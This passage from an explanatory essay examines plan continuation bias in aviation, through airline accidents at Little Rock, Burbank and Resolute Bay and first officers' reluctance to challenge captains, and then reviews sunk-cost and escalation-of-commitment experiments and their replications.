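| 1 in 100 | 10 | 4.0% | 17.3 | Divert |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.84% | 3.7 | Divert |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.17% | 0.76 | Continue |
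| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Continue |

If the chance of a crash is 1 in 1,000, a pilot who compared average losses would be indifferent, but prospect theory predicts that the pilot would divert without much hesitation. With these parameters, when the average loss from gambling equals the certain loss, gambling is preferred only if the chance of losing is above about one in four. The parameters come from choices between sums of money, and the loss assigned to a crash is invented, so the direction of the result matters but the exact figures mean little for flying. Fear of a certain loss can explain why a pilot puts off a diversion to have another look, but for a rare and fatal outcome the same theory predicts more caution than a comparison of average losses would justify.

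A pilot who underestimates the risk will still continue. According to the table, a pilot who believes the chance of a crash is 1 in 10,000 flies on, even if the true chance is 1 in 100. The misjudged visibility in Wiegmann and Goh's simulator could produce this kind of error. But a pilot who held the same belief and compared average losses would also continue, since an average loss of 0.1 is less than a certain loss of 1. The mistaken probability is therefore enough to explain the choice without the loss frame.

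Experience can lead pilots to underestimate a risk. If each flight into marginal weather carries a 1% chance of a crash, a pilot has an 82% chance of making twenty of them without one. A pilot who does so may treat the risk as close to zero. Accident statistics alone make the danger look greater. In Batt and O'Hare's data, 76% of the accidents on visual flights into IMC were fatal, but only about 12% of all the reported flights into IMC were, and including unreported flights that ended safely would lower that figure further. Many survivors have therefore learned from their own flying that they can get through cloud.

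If this were the only effect of experience, the most experienced pilots would be the boldest. O'Hare's 2024 pilots fit that pattern, but the 2002 pilots don't. Pilots presumably also get better at recognising bad weather as they fly more, and these experiments can't separate the two effects.

Putting off a diversion can also make the remaining choices worse. Batt and O'Hare point out that a precautionary landing may be the safest option left to a pilot who has passed up the chance to turn back. In their data, 28.8% of precautionary landings damaged the aircraft, compared with 17.4% of flights into IMC, so a pilot worried mainly about the aircraft might fly on. The injury data favor landing, however, because only one of the 60 precautionary landings caused a serious injury.

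## Airline approaches continued to a crash, and the second pilot's part

The pilots at Calabasas and Dawsonville decided alone. An airline crew has a second pilot, written limits on wind and visibility, and a dispatcher on the ground who follows the weather. Yet airline crews continue approaches they should abandon, sometimes after the second pilot has noticed the problem.

### Little Rock, 1 June 1999

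American Airlines Flight 1420 left Dallas/Fort Worth for Little Rock, Arkansas, at 10:40 pm, more than two hours late, with 139 passengers and six crew. According to the NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Landing, American Airlines Flight 1420* (2001), the first officer had told the gate agents that the flight had to leave by 11:16 because of the pilots' duty-time limit. He had also suggested that the dispatcher find another aircraft or cancel the flight.

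At 10:54 the dispatcher warned the crew that weather might affect the arrival, and suggested hurrying to get there before the thunderstorms. The first officer later told investigators that nobody discussed delaying or diverting. The flight papers named two alternate airports, Nashville and Dallas/Fort Worth, where the flight had started. Diverting would have left the passengers at one of them in the middle of the night.

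At 11:34 the tower controller reported a thunderstorm north-west of the airport, with gusts of 44 knots. The crew could see lightning, but the storm looked about 15 miles from the airport and they thought they had some time. Five minutes later the controller warned of windshear, a sharp change of wind over a short distance. The crew asked to land in the opposite direction, on runway 4R, for a headwind. They had to fly away from the airport and come back to line up with it, so for several minutes the radar in the aircraft's nose pointed away from the storm. They tried to save time with a short visual approach, lost sight of the airport behind a cloud at 11:44, and switched to an instrument approach. Each change dealt with the latest problem and kept Little Rock as the destination.

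At 11:46:52 the captain said they were going right into the storm. The controller was reporting heavy rain and a runway visual range (the distance a pilot should be able to see down the runway) of 3,000 feet. The captain said they couldn't land with that, but the first officer correctly told him that the minimum was 2,400 feet, and the captain accepted it. Less than a minute later the controller reported a visual range of 1,600 feet. About six seconds after that, the captain said they were established on the final approach. Federal and company rules let a crew already established on the final approach continue to decision height even if the reported visibility has fallen below the minimum.

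The crew had also discussed the crosswind limit for a wet runway. The captain correctly thought it was 20 knots, and the first officer thought it was 25. The first officer took out the manual to check, but the captain signalled to him to put it away. To apply the limit, one of them then had to compare it with the crosswind, which is the wind speed multiplied by the sine of the angle between the wind and the runway. The runway points to about 040 degrees.

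| Time | Reported wind | Crosswind on runway 4R, without gusts |
|---|---|---|
| 11:47:08 | 350° at 30 knots | 23 knots |
| 11:47:53 | 350° at 32 knots | 25 knots |
| about 11:48:30 | 340° at 31 knots | 27 knots |
| 11:49:10 | 330° at 28 knots | 26 knots |
| 11:49:32 | 330° at 25 knots | 23 knots |
| 11:49:53 | 320° at 23 knots | 23 knots |

The crosswind was over the limit in all six wind reports. The wind speed fell from 32 knots to 23, which could have made a pilot think conditions were improving, but the wind was also turning to blow more directly across the runway. The first officer read the first report back as 030° at 45 knots, which would have been a strong headwind with a crosswind of only 8 knots.

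About 400 feet above the ground, the aircraft drifted to the right. The first officer told investigators that he said "go around" at about this time, though not in a very strong voice. He looked over to see whether the captain had heard, and saw that he was intent on flying and, the first officer thought, doing a good job. The cockpit recorder picked up an unintelligible comment at about that time. Berman and Dismukes leave open whether the first officer spoke in their Flight Safety Foundation article.

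The captain lost sight of the runway, found it again and landed at 11:50:20. The crew had forgotten to arm the spoilers, wing panels that rise on landing to put the aircraft's weight on its wheels, so the brakes worked poorly. The aircraft ran off the far end of the runway, and eleven people died, including the captain.

Abandoning the approach became harder as it went on. At 11:44 the aircraft was at 3,300 feet and the crew could have turned away. By the time the first officer thought of a go-around, the aircraft was at 400 feet with a thunderstorm over the field, and both climbing away and landing were dangerous.

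### Burbank, 5 March 2000

According to Berman and Dismukes, controllers brought Southwest Airlines Flight 1455, a Boeing 737, in high and fast, with a tailwind aloft. At 6:04 pm a controller told the crew to keep at least 230 knots until advised. Four minutes later, controllers cleared the crew for a visual approach, provided they stayed at or above 3,000 feet until they had passed a radio beacon at Van Nuys. The captain looked at the runway and thought he could make it.

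Southwest's procedures called for a stabilised approach by 1,000 feet above the runway, with speed, descent rate, path and configuration all within set limits. At that height Flight 1455 was more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the desired rate. The engines were at idle, and the flaps were not yet set for landing because the aircraft was too fast to extend them. Below 1,000 feet the ground proximity warning system repeatedly sounded "sink rate" and "pull up".

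The first officer could see that the approach was outside the limits, but he said nothing because he could also see that the captain was doing all he could to correct it. The limits existed for approaches that a pilot was still struggling to correct at 1,000 feet. The first officer's reasoning would have justified silence on almost any bad approach.

The aircraft touched down at 182 knots, more than 40 knots above the target. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the aircraft had at least 1.6 times as much energy to lose as planned, on a runway of 6,032 feet. It broke through a fence, crossed a street and stopped near a service station. Two passengers were seriously injured. A go-around would have used some fuel and taken a few minutes. It might also have embarrassed the captain. *The Limits of Expertise*, a set of NASA slides by Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos (2006), lists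 the fear of looking unskilled among the possible reasons why crews don't abandon unstabilised approaches.

### Why nobody asked whether it would work

The NTSB concluded that the crews caused both accidents. Berman and Dismukes accept that the pilots could have prevented them, but argue that almost any experienced crew would have been vulnerable to the same errors if they had known only what these pilots knew at each moment. They give three linked reasons.

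People are less likely to notice signs of a situation they don't expect. The Little Rock crew expected to arrive before the storm, and the Burbank captain expected the descent to be manageable. Neither expectation was foolish when the pilots formed it.

The evidence against the plan also arrived in pieces. At Little Rock the crew had the view through the windshield, the radar, a recorded weather broadcast that went out of date during the approach, and a series of wind reports. To recognize that the storm had reached the airport, they had to hold all of this in working memory and combine it while flying. At Burbank the aircraft was plainly too high and too fast, but it was not clear whether the crew could correct this in time. No airline cockpit then had a display that projected an aircraft's energy all the way to the point where it would stop on the runway.

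Berman and Dismukes call the third reason snowballing workload. Stress and overload narrow attention, so pilots do less of the checking that might lead them to stop, and continuing adds to their work. At the descent rate Berman and Dismukes report for Flight 1455, 2,624 feet a minute, an aircraft loses 1,000 feet in about 23 seconds, compared with about 70 seconds at a third of that rate. Because the crew continued, they had less than half a minute to slow down, extend the flaps, watch an aircraft that was slow to clear the runway and judge whether the landing would work. The captain said afterwards that he had no idea he was going so fast. The Little Rock pilots had been awake for more than 16 hours, and their first officer remembered "how fast and compressed everything seemed to happen".

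Workload explains the last few minutes well, but not why the Little Rock crew had no other plan. At 10:54 they still had almost an hour left, and nobody brought up diverting. Berman and Dismukes recommend that crews ask what would happen if their assumptions were wrong, how they would know, and whether they would know in time. During the cruise, the Little Rock crew could have looked up the crosswind limit, agreed that the first officer would work out the crosswind from each report, and decided to divert to Nashville if it went above 20 knots.

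The claim that almost any crew would have been vulnerable is harder to test. Dismukes and colleagues say that nobody can know for certain why a particular crew made a particular error. They also cite research from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory showing that crews on approach quite often fly through storm cells, so the Little Rock crew were not unusual in flying close to a storm. Orasanu, Fischer and Davison (2002), in *Risk Perception*, add that the closer pilots in the same research were to the airport, the more likely they were to fly through a storm rather than around it. This could be a completion effect, or it could be that an aircraft lined up with a runway has less room to go around anything.

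### Counting the accidents

Three studies give a rough idea of how common continuation is. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covered accidents that had received a major investigation and in which the agency had cited the crew. The NASA study behind Berman and Dismukes's article used a later set of accidents. Berman and Dismukes also report a result from a Flight Safety Foundation task force, which reviewed accidents and incidents in its work on approach and landing and on controlled flight into terrain.

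| Set | Cases | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB | 37 US airline accidents, 1978–1990 | Tactical decision errors in 25, about three-quarters of them continuations |
| NASA | 19 US airline accidents, 1991–2000, attributed mainly to crew error | Plan continuation bias apparent in at least 9 |
| Flight Safety Foundation | Accidents and incidents reviewed by the task force | Press-on-itis involved in 42% |

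The "three-quarters" in the first row comes from Orasanu and colleagues, who re-examined the NTSB's cases. It may be a share of the 25 accidents or of the errors in them. If they meant accidents, continuation played a part in about 19 of the 37. The NTSB's own count was narrower, covering 16 failures by captains to go around in 10 accidents. Half of those failures involved an unstabilised approach.

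The researchers defined and selected their cases differently, so the similar shares in the three sets (about half, just under half and 42%) are not directly comparable. The NTSB and NASA sets also contain only accidents blamed at least partly on the crew, so the share among all airline accidents would presumably be lower. Like the figures for flights into cloud, these counts leave out crews who continued and landed without trouble, as Orasanu and Martin acknowledge of the NTSB's cases. There must be many such crews, since an analysis of 16,000 flights cited in the NASA slides found that more than 1% arrived too high or too fast and went on to unstabilised approaches.

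### What first officers leave unchallenged

Monitoring means watching what the other pilot does and decides, and challenging means speaking up when something looks wrong. The NTSB found that pilots had failed to do one or both in 31 of the 37 accidents it reviewed. In 53 of the 70 failures it counted, the agency had named the unchallenged error as a cause of the accident.

Crews left 28 of the 51 tactical decision errors (55%) unchallenged, compared with 42 of the 181 other errors (23%). Among those other errors, 11 of the 73 errors of procedure (15%), such as a missed checklist, went unchallenged. If a captain forgets to switch on a piece of equipment before take-off, a first officer can point it out without an argument, but a first officer who tells a captain that he should have gone around is questioning his judgment.

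A captain's failure to go around is also hard to challenge because no new action marks the error as he continues the approach. He may still have many seconds to act, so the first officer can keep waiting in the hope that he will. Of the 28 unchallenged decision errors, 20 were failures to act.

The NTSB could not tell from its records whether the monitoring pilots had missed the errors or had noticed them and kept quiet, and the two problems need different remedies. The first officer at Burbank noticed and kept quiet. The Little Rock case is more complicated because the first officer helped the plan along for most of the approach. He proposed the short approach, supplied the visibility minimum that answered the captain's doubt, and pointed out the runway when the captain couldn't find it. Less than a minute before touchdown, he told the captain that he was right on course and should stay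 there. To object half a minute later, he would have had to reverse his own advice as well as the captain's decision.

Captains were flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually take turns. The NTSB drew no conclusion from this, but it cited a NASA simulator experiment in which captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying than when the first officer was. A captain who is flying also has to change his own plan, and the first officer monitoring him is his junior. An authority gradient is a difference in rank or standing that makes it harder for a junior to challenge a senior.

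Orasanu and colleagues found little sign that pilots think much about the social risk of challenging a captain. They asked pilots at a major US airline what came to mind when they thought about risk. Physical safety made up 79% of the answers and careers 16%. Social risk, which included "Telling a captain to go around or divert", shared the remaining 5% with two other categories. I wouldn't take the 5% as a measure of how reluctant pilots are to challenge a captain, because an open survey question may not bring out a reluctance they feel only when they have to speak.

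### Resolute Bay, 20 August 2011

The first officer of First Air Flight 6560 repeatedly spoke up. The Boeing 737 was on a charter flight from Yellowknife to Resolute Bay in the Canadian Arctic when it hit a hill about a nautical mile east of the runway, killing twelve of the fifteen people on board. The weather had been getting worse, and before the descent the crew and their dispatcher had discussed turning back or going to the alternate airport but agreed to continue.

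The crew were using an instrument landing system, in which a radio beam called the localizer marks the line of the runway. According to FlightGlobal's summary of the findings, the captain had probably moved the control wheel in a way that switched the autopilot from following the beam to holding a heading, and neither pilot realised it. The aircraft drifted right, towards the hill. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A11H0002* gives what the pilots said next, mostly in paraphrase.

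| Time (UTC) | First officer | Captain |
|---|---|---|
| 16:39:13 to 16:39:37 | Makes five statements about being off the desired track | Is satisfied that the autopilot is tracking properly |
| 16:40:07 | Asks him to confirm that the localizer needle is fully deflected | Agrees, and asks why, since they are on the localizer |
| 16:40:11 to 16:40:17 | Says they are not on it, and reminds him of the hill | Says the autopilot has captured it |
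| 16:40:25 | Asks whether they did something wrong | |
| 16:40:30 | Gives his opinion that they should abandon the approach and then solve the problem | Plans to continue |
| 16:40:35 | Acknowledges the plan | |
| 16:41:46.6 | Uses the captain's first name and says "I don't like this" | |
| 16:41:49.0 | "Go for it" | |
| 16:41:50.1 | "Go around" | Calls for go-around thrust at 16:41:51.2 |

The aircraft hit the hill at 16:41:51.8.

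Brian MacDonald, who led the investigation, said the co-pilot made "no concrete suggestion or direction" about a go-around, according to Canadian Aviator's *Cockpit Confusion Preceded First Air Crash*. That seems harsh, since at 16:40:30 the co-pilot did say he thought they should abandon the approach. But stating an opinion left the decision to the captain, who continued. Linguists call this softening mitigated speech. A junior can describe the problem ("we're way off", as the first officer said at Little Rock), ask a question, offer an opinion or give an order. The softer forms are polite because they let the senior reach the conclusion himself. The captain of Flight 6560 was trying to slow down, set the flaps and get back to the right descent path, so he had little attention left to work out what his colleague meant.

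The captain called for thrust about a second after the first officer said the standard words "go around". The same words might have saved the flight 80 seconds earlier, but this is uncertain because the captain may have been responding to the ground proximity warning, which had sounded two and a half seconds before the first officer said them. The captain could have taken the first officer's previous attempt, "Go for it", to mean the opposite of what he intended.

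The two pilots also spent most of their time arguing about where the aircraft was and which instrument to trust. They did not need to settle either question, because First Air's rules required a go-around whenever the localizer needle was fully deflected, whatever the reason. At 16:40:08, 104 seconds before the crash, the captain agreed that the needle was fully deflected. The aircraft was still more than 1,000 feet above the airport. If the first officer had said that full deflection required a go-around, the captain could have gone around without admitting he was wrong about the autopilot.

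The first officer was himself overloaded. He told the tower that they were three miles out when they were less than one. He had been a captain on a smaller type at the same airline, but he had 103 hours on the Boeing 737 and the captain had 5,200. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) thought he deferred to the captain because he was new to the aircraft, so an authority gradient can affect even a pilot who is used to command.

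### Who may stop the approach

First Air's two-communication rule allowed the first officer to take control if the pilot flying became incapacitated, whether obviously or subtly. This captain was answering questions and moving the controls, but the TSB judged him subtly incapacitated because he persisted despite the warnings. It thought the first officer had probably not recognised this, and I find it hard to see how he could have. By that standard, a captain who hears an objection and overrules it may be incapacitated or may just disagree, and the first officer has to decide which while the aircraft descends. The TSB recognised this weakness in the rule. It also cited three other occurrences in which a first officer gave warnings but did not take control, all at companies with some version of the rule.

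A graded challenge protocol gives the junior pilot a sequence to follow. The TSB mentions PACE, which stands for probing, alerting, challenging and emergency warning. On Flight 6560, the question about the needle would count as a probe, the reminder about the hill as an alert and the proposal to abandon the approach as a challenge. When the captain rejected the challenge, the first officer's next step would have been to give an emergency warning, then take control if the captain still continued. First Air had no such procedure. The first officer acknowledged the captain's plan and went back to giving him information about their position.

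But each step takes time. The first officer took 77 seconds to go from his first remark to proposing that they abandon the approach. At the rate Berman and Dismukes give, Flight 1455 would have descended from 1,000 feet to the ground in less than half a minute. A first officer at that height needs to be able to go straight to the last step.

An airline can require the pilot who is flying to go around whenever either pilot calls "go around." Suppose each pilot, judging independently, would stop 80% of bad approaches and mistakenly stop 5% of good ones.

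| Rule | Bad approaches stopped | Good approaches stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Both pilots must agree to stop | 64% | 0.25% |
| The captain decides | 80% | 5% |
| Either pilot can stop | 96% | 9.75% |

If 100 approaches in 10,000 are bad, letting either pilot call a go-around stops 16 more of them than leaving the decision to the captain, but adds about 470 unnecessary go-arounds, or roughly 29 for each extra bad approach stopped. If one bad approach in a hundred ends in a crash, the airline makes about 2,900 unnecessary go-arounds to prevent one crash. I think that is worthwhile if a go-around only uses fuel and time, but each one also carries some risk. The numbers are invented, and assuming that the pilots make mistakes independently makes the rule look better than it is. Two pilots who have heard the same forecast and made the same plan will often miss the same things, as the Little Rock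 crew seem to have done.

Making a binding call is also easier for the first officer than taking the controls, because it leaves the captain flying and doesn't require proof that anything is wrong with him.

### Training first officers to speak

Both pilots of Flight 6560 had taken courses in crew resource management, which Transport Canada's *Best practices crew resource management* (2023) defines as practices focused on areas including threat and error management, communication and situational awareness. The first officer had taken his last refresher five months before the crash. The crash is weak evidence against good training, though, because First Air's course was too short and did not cover all the required material, according to Radio Canada International's *Captain ignored co-pilot’s warnings before plane crash in Canadian Arctic*.

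In 1994 the NTSB proposed that the pilot flying should sometimes make a deliberate mistake in simulator sessions, so that first officers could practise challenging errors. In an ordinary session the captain may fly perfectly, leaving the first officer nothing to challenge. The agency recognised that deliberate mistakes might teach bad habits but judged the benefits greater. After a 2009 crash in which the first officer did not press the captain about continuing an approach with uneven flaps, the agency was still asking for similar exercises. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the NTSB wanted role-play or simulator sessions to teach first officers to voice their concerns assertively, and captains to lead in a way that supports them.

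There is little evidence behind these proposals. The NTSB quoted research by NASA and the FAA which found that pilots' attitudes improved after an initial course but tended to decline without refreshers. That supports repeating the course, but a pilot who leaves it believing in speaking up may still say nothing at 400 feet. The NTSB also could not compare airlines, because the FAA kept no database of which ones offered such simulator training or to whom.

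Some evidence suggests that crews do better when the pilots have flown together before. In a NASA simulator study, such crews made fewer serious errors. Among the NTSB's accidents, 11 of the 15 with usable records (73%) happened on the crew's first day together. The NTSB could estimate the expected share for two airlines, and it was 7% at one and 30% at the other. The difference is large, although the sample is small and new pairings may be more common among inexperienced first officers.

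The NTSB's idea of training with deliberate mistakes could also be tested in an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign crews to ordinary training or to practice with deliberate mistakes, then have each captain continue an unstabilised approach in the simulator some months later. They would record whether the first officer objected, in what words and at what height. In a second test, first officers would be told to object, without the captains' knowledge, to see whether the captains went around. Both tests are needed because an objection may not stop the approach. The first officer of Flight 6560 began objecting more than two and a half minutes before the crash.

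## The investment experiment and the sunk-cost studies

An experimenter can give two groups the same failing investment project and tell only one group that they chose it. This comes close to repeating the Little Rock approach with a captain who took over someone else's plan, which nobody can do. Staw (1976) ran this experiment in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, using a role-playing exercise with 240 business students.

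### Ten million dollars, then twenty million

Each student played a financial officer at a company with falling earnings. The company could put $10 million into research and development at only one of its two largest divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Half the students chose the division themselves, and the other half learned that an earlier officer had chosen it. All of them then read a report on the next five years. For half of each group, the funded division had recovered, and for the other half it had kept declining. Finally, each student split another $20 million between the two divisions in any proportion.

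The division that had received the first $10 million got these average amounts:

| | Division had recovered | Division had declined |
|---|---|---|
| Student had chosen it | about $9 million | about $13 million |
| Earlier officer had chosen it | about $8 million | about $9 million |

An even split would have been $10 million, so only the students who had picked a losing division themselves gave it the larger share. Staw attributed this to self-justification. As Davis and Bobko (1986) summarise the idea, people who feel responsible for a setback try to justify their earlier decision by committing more to it. If the division recovers, the first $10 million will look like a sound choice, whereas moving the money elsewhere would mean admitting that it wasn't.

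After a decline, students who had chosen a division gave it about $4 million more than students who had inherited it. After a recovery, they gave it only about $1 million more. The students who chose the division may have had a higher opinion of it that one bad report didn't change, but that can't account for most of the $4 million gap, because the same opinion should have led to a similar gap after a good report.

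Bowen's objection that feedback is often ambiguous is harder to answer. The report described how the division had done, and students could infer little from that about what another million would earn there. A division that is losing ground may need research money more than one that is thriving, so the students who gave $13 million may not have made a mistake. But ambiguity doesn't explain why students who had made the first choice spent more than others who read the same report.

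In *A learning-based explanation of escalation of commitment, sunk cost, and entrapment*, people invested in a stock through a training phase and then through a period of continuous losses. Only those whose training had mixed losses and returns in an irregular order kept investing through the losses. Someone who has lost money at random in half of all rounds should expect a one-in-eight chance of losing in all of the next three, so a short losing run is weak evidence that anything has changed. This may explain why they persisted.

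### Attempts to repeat the result

Researchers have had trouble reproducing Staw's finding. Singer and Singer (1986) repeated only the condition that had produced the $13 million and found no escalation. Some participants, including people who tend to dwell on threatening information, cut the share of money going to the division they had chosen. Others split the money about evenly.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tried again to replicate the effect with 365 participants and failed. Participants invested more in the more promising projects. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists this failure and a mixed result from 2022. Another entry, *Deescalation strategies*, lists a failed replication of an experiment on reducing escalation. The most recent attempt, *A Replication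 and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), was preregistered and reports "partial support" for Staw.

Some evidence from people with more business experience supports him. Schmidt, in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, studied 285 business people on executive MBA courses and found that commitment to a failing product was generally higher among those personally responsible for it.

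Staw's self-justification theory may well be right about real managers, but his experiment is no longer strong evidence for it. A defender of the theory could reasonably say that a role-play on paper makes nobody feel responsible, so a failure to find the effect there means little for managers with careers at stake. The same objection applies to Staw's own result, which also came from a role-play.

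### Theatre tickets

Arkes and Blumer varied the money spent rather than the responsibility for spending it. They randomly assigned the first 60 buyers of season tickets to Ohio University's theatre to one of three prices, and explained the lower prices as a promotion. They excluded six people who had bought tickets as couples and counted how many tickets the others used.

| Price paid | People | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
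|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets than either of the other groups. Based on the reported tests, this difference is roughly 0.6 of a standard deviation, which is sizeable. The experiment recorded real choices over six months, and assigning prices at random is a strong design.

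The result is still fragile. It is significant only on one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and price had no significant effect in the overall analysis. People who had paid $13 went no more often than people who had paid $8, though they should have if the sunk-cost effect grows with the money spent. Perhaps any discount, large or small, made the plays seem less worth seeing.

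The sunk-cost effect had faded by the second half of the season. Roth and colleagues pooled 98 measurements of the effect and found clear evidence that it exists, though its size depended on the type of decision. They also found the same weakening over time in decisions about whether to use something already paid for.

### The nearly finished aircraft

Arkes and Blumer's most quoted result comes from a questionnaire in which students imagined running an airline company with a $10 million project to build an aircraft that radar could not detect. With the project 90% complete, another firm began selling a faster and cheaper one. Asked whether to spend the last 10% of the money, 41 of 48 students said yes. Other students were asked whether to start such a project with their last $1 million when the rival aircraft was already on sale, and only 10 of 60 said yes.

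The old project had already used about $9 million, but it was also 90% complete. The new one had no past spending and no progress, so the comparison can't show whether the money or the nearness to completion made the difference. Arkes and Blumer were concerned about a different problem, that a $1 million aircraft might sound shoddy. They raised the cost of the new project to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 students said yes. But the new project would now cost ten times as much to finish as the old one, so even someone who ignored past spending would have preferred the old one.

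Conlon and Garland (1993) varied spending and completion separately in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*. In their first experiment, 582 business students read about a company's project to develop a sonar-scrambling material for submarines. On average, students put the chance that they would approve the next $1 million at 60% when the project was 10% complete and 72% when it was 90% complete. Whether the company had spent $1 million or $9 million made no significant difference.

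The second experiment used the radar project again, with 226 students. The last column of the table was calculated for this report and assumes that the remaining work will cost as much per percentage point as the work so far.

| Spent so far | Complete | Stated chance of approving the next $1 million | Implied cost to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | 40% | $9 million |
| $9 million | 10% | 39% | $81 million |
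| $1 million | 90% | 59% | $0.1 million |
| $9 million | 90% | 58% | $1 million |

Being closer to completion raised willingness by 19 points, about 0.7 of a standard deviation, while the amount already spent had no effect. The students also seem to have ignored the cost still to come, which differs ninefold between the last two rows. A person following the forward-looking rule would consider that cost and ignore the percentage completed. Conlon and Garland suspect that finishing the project replaces making money as the goal, which fits the figures better than the idea that the students calculated what finishing would cost.

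The lack of a sunk-cost effect is less certain. Conlon and Garland concede that a project that has used $9 million to get 10% of the way looks badly managed. The $9 million may have made some students want to continue while the poor progress made them want to stop, and the two reactions could have cancelled out. They would have had to cancel almost exactly at both 10% and 90% completion, though, which seems unlikely. However, in another experiment, about an information technology project, willingness to continue rose with both spending and completion, and participants gave spending as their reason more often than completion.

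Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, later pooled the research on what makes people escalate. Across more than 160 studies, people who had already put in more money or time escalated more. But pooling can't separate the effect of spending from the effect of being closer to completion when the two rise together in the underlying studies. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* takes the review as evidence that escalation has several causes, including protecting one's image, conflicts between a manager's interests and the company's, and a lack of information or options.

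### Losses, waste and other people's money

Arkes and Blumer offered two explanations. One comes from Richard Thaler, who applied prospect theory to the football game in the blizzard. Under the formula used above for pilots, each further dollar lost hurts a little less. Suppose that sitting through the blizzard is as bad as losing $12, which feels like 8.9, and that the game is just enjoyable enough to make up for it. The man with the free ticket is then indifferent. His friend has already lost $12, so the blizzard raises his felt loss from 8.9 to 16.4. That increase of 7.5 is less than the 8.9 he gains from enjoying the game, so he goes.

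The theory also predicts persistence with the aircraft. Students who had sunk money into it put its chance of financial success at 41% on average, so their estimated chance of losing was far above the 25% at which people start to prefer a gamble to an equal certain loss. The 41% may be too high, since students with nothing invested said 34%. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether such optimism leads people to invest or follows from having decided to, but later work suggests the decision comes first.

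The other explanation is that people hate to appear wasteful. Arkes and Blumer asked students whether they would buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent printing press for $10,000. 77% said yes if they had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, but only 53% did if they had spent it on a press of their own, although the competitor's press would have improved their printing by the same percentage in both cases. Buying it would have made their own new press look like a waste. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a registered replication of later work by Arkes, reproduced two of the three studies it tested.

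Self-justification does not easily explain sunk-cost effects when somebody else spent the money, because participants have no decision of their own to defend. In *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, Olivola (2018) ran eight experiments with 6,076 people and found that other people's sunk costs also influence their choices. In one scenario, described in APS's *How Other People's Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy*, participants said whether they would go on eating a cake that they, a friend, an acquaintance from work or a stranger had bought. The effect appeared when someone else had paid, and how close that person was to the participant made no obvious difference.

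Arkes and Blumer's data had already suggested that most of the sunk-cost effect remains without personal responsibility, though responsibility may add to it. When the aircraft belonged to a company the students were only reading about, 64% would finish the old project and 5% would start the new one, a gap of 58 points. The gap was 69 points when students imagined themselves as president.

Each pair of explanations makes different predictions somewhere:

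| Explanations | Where their predictions differ | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Self-justification or waste aversion | If someone else spent the money, only waste aversion predicts a pull to continue | The pull remained in Olivola's experiments |
| Self-justification or loss framing | If the loss is the same, only self-justification predicts that whoever chose the project will persist more | Staw found this; Białek and colleagues did not |
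| Self-justification or completion | Self-justification predicts an effect of responsibility; completion predicts an effect of the percentage finished | Only the percentage mattered to Conlon and Garland's students |
| Waste aversion or loss framing | Only waste aversion predicts turning down a bargain that makes an earlier purchase redundant | More of Arkes and Blumer's students turned down the second press |
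| Waste aversion or completion | If two projects are equally near the end, only waste aversion predicts more persistence with the dearer one | No difference for Conlon and Garland's students |
| Loss framing or completion | If a project is going well, only completion predicts a stronger pull near the end | The pull was as strong when the competitor's product was worse |

No single explanation covers all of these results. The completion explanation fits best, but the three results it explains all come from one pair of experiments, and Conlon and Garland doubt that their role-play made anyone feel responsible. It also can't explain the theatre tickets, since a season-ticket holder who stays at home leaves no project unfinished. *Evidence for an Interpersonal Sunk Cost Effect in the absence of Waste* is a problem for waste aversion. It reports that another person's effort made participants more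 likely to persist even when that effort could have gone towards a new goal instead of being wasted.

### Good reasons to count what is spent

McAfee and colleagues defend sunk-cost reasoning, and if they are right, some of the people in these studies may have been behaving sensibly. Of their defences, the one based on reputation has the most experimental support. Umphres (2020) reports four experiments and a replication, with 2,754 American adults. Observers rated decision makers who escalated after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. The pattern reversed when there was no earlier investment, so observers weren't just rewarding boldness. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) studied 3,888 people and found that those who escalate are both more trusted and more trustworthy.

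A manager who wants a reputation for reliability can therefore gain by finishing what she started. But the company pays for the project, so a choice that is rational for her may still be bad for her employer. Reputation also explains Olivola's results poorly, because it made no difference whether the people who had incurred the costs could see them being honoured.

Limited time can also justify persistence. McAfee and colleagues point out that it leaves people less opportunity to recover the cost of trying something new. Suppose that switching to a better project costs 20 and brings in 5 more each year. Someone with ten years left would gain 30 by switching, while someone with three years left would lose 5.

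They also argue that a large loss can make a project more worth exploring, because it suggests that the results vary widely. A firm that pays 5 to find out whether a project will gain or lose 6, with equal chances, expects to end up 2 worse off, even if it can stop on bad news. If the project will gain or lose 30, the same firm expects to end up 10 better off, although the average result of the project is zero in both cases.

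*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes Felix Hoeffler's argument that persisting also helps people learn, because those who keep dropping projects before they finish never find out what the projects were worth. Limited memory, the defence in Baliga and Ely's model, seems to apply less to the questionnaires, which put all the relevant facts on one page. A defender could answer that participants follow a habit that serves them well outside the laboratory. The essay lists several experiments in which the sunk-cost effect shrank when people could learn from repeated results, as one would expect of a habit that gives way to better information.

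Outside the laboratory, the size of the effect is uncertain. *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind* notes that researchers have mostly asked people to predict what they would do, and *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* calls the evidence from actual behaviour "limited and inconsistent". The theatre-goers did make real choices, and the defences apply poorly to them because their ticket prices were random. Unless a discount made the plays look worse, someone who had paid $15 had no more reason to go than someone who had paid $8.

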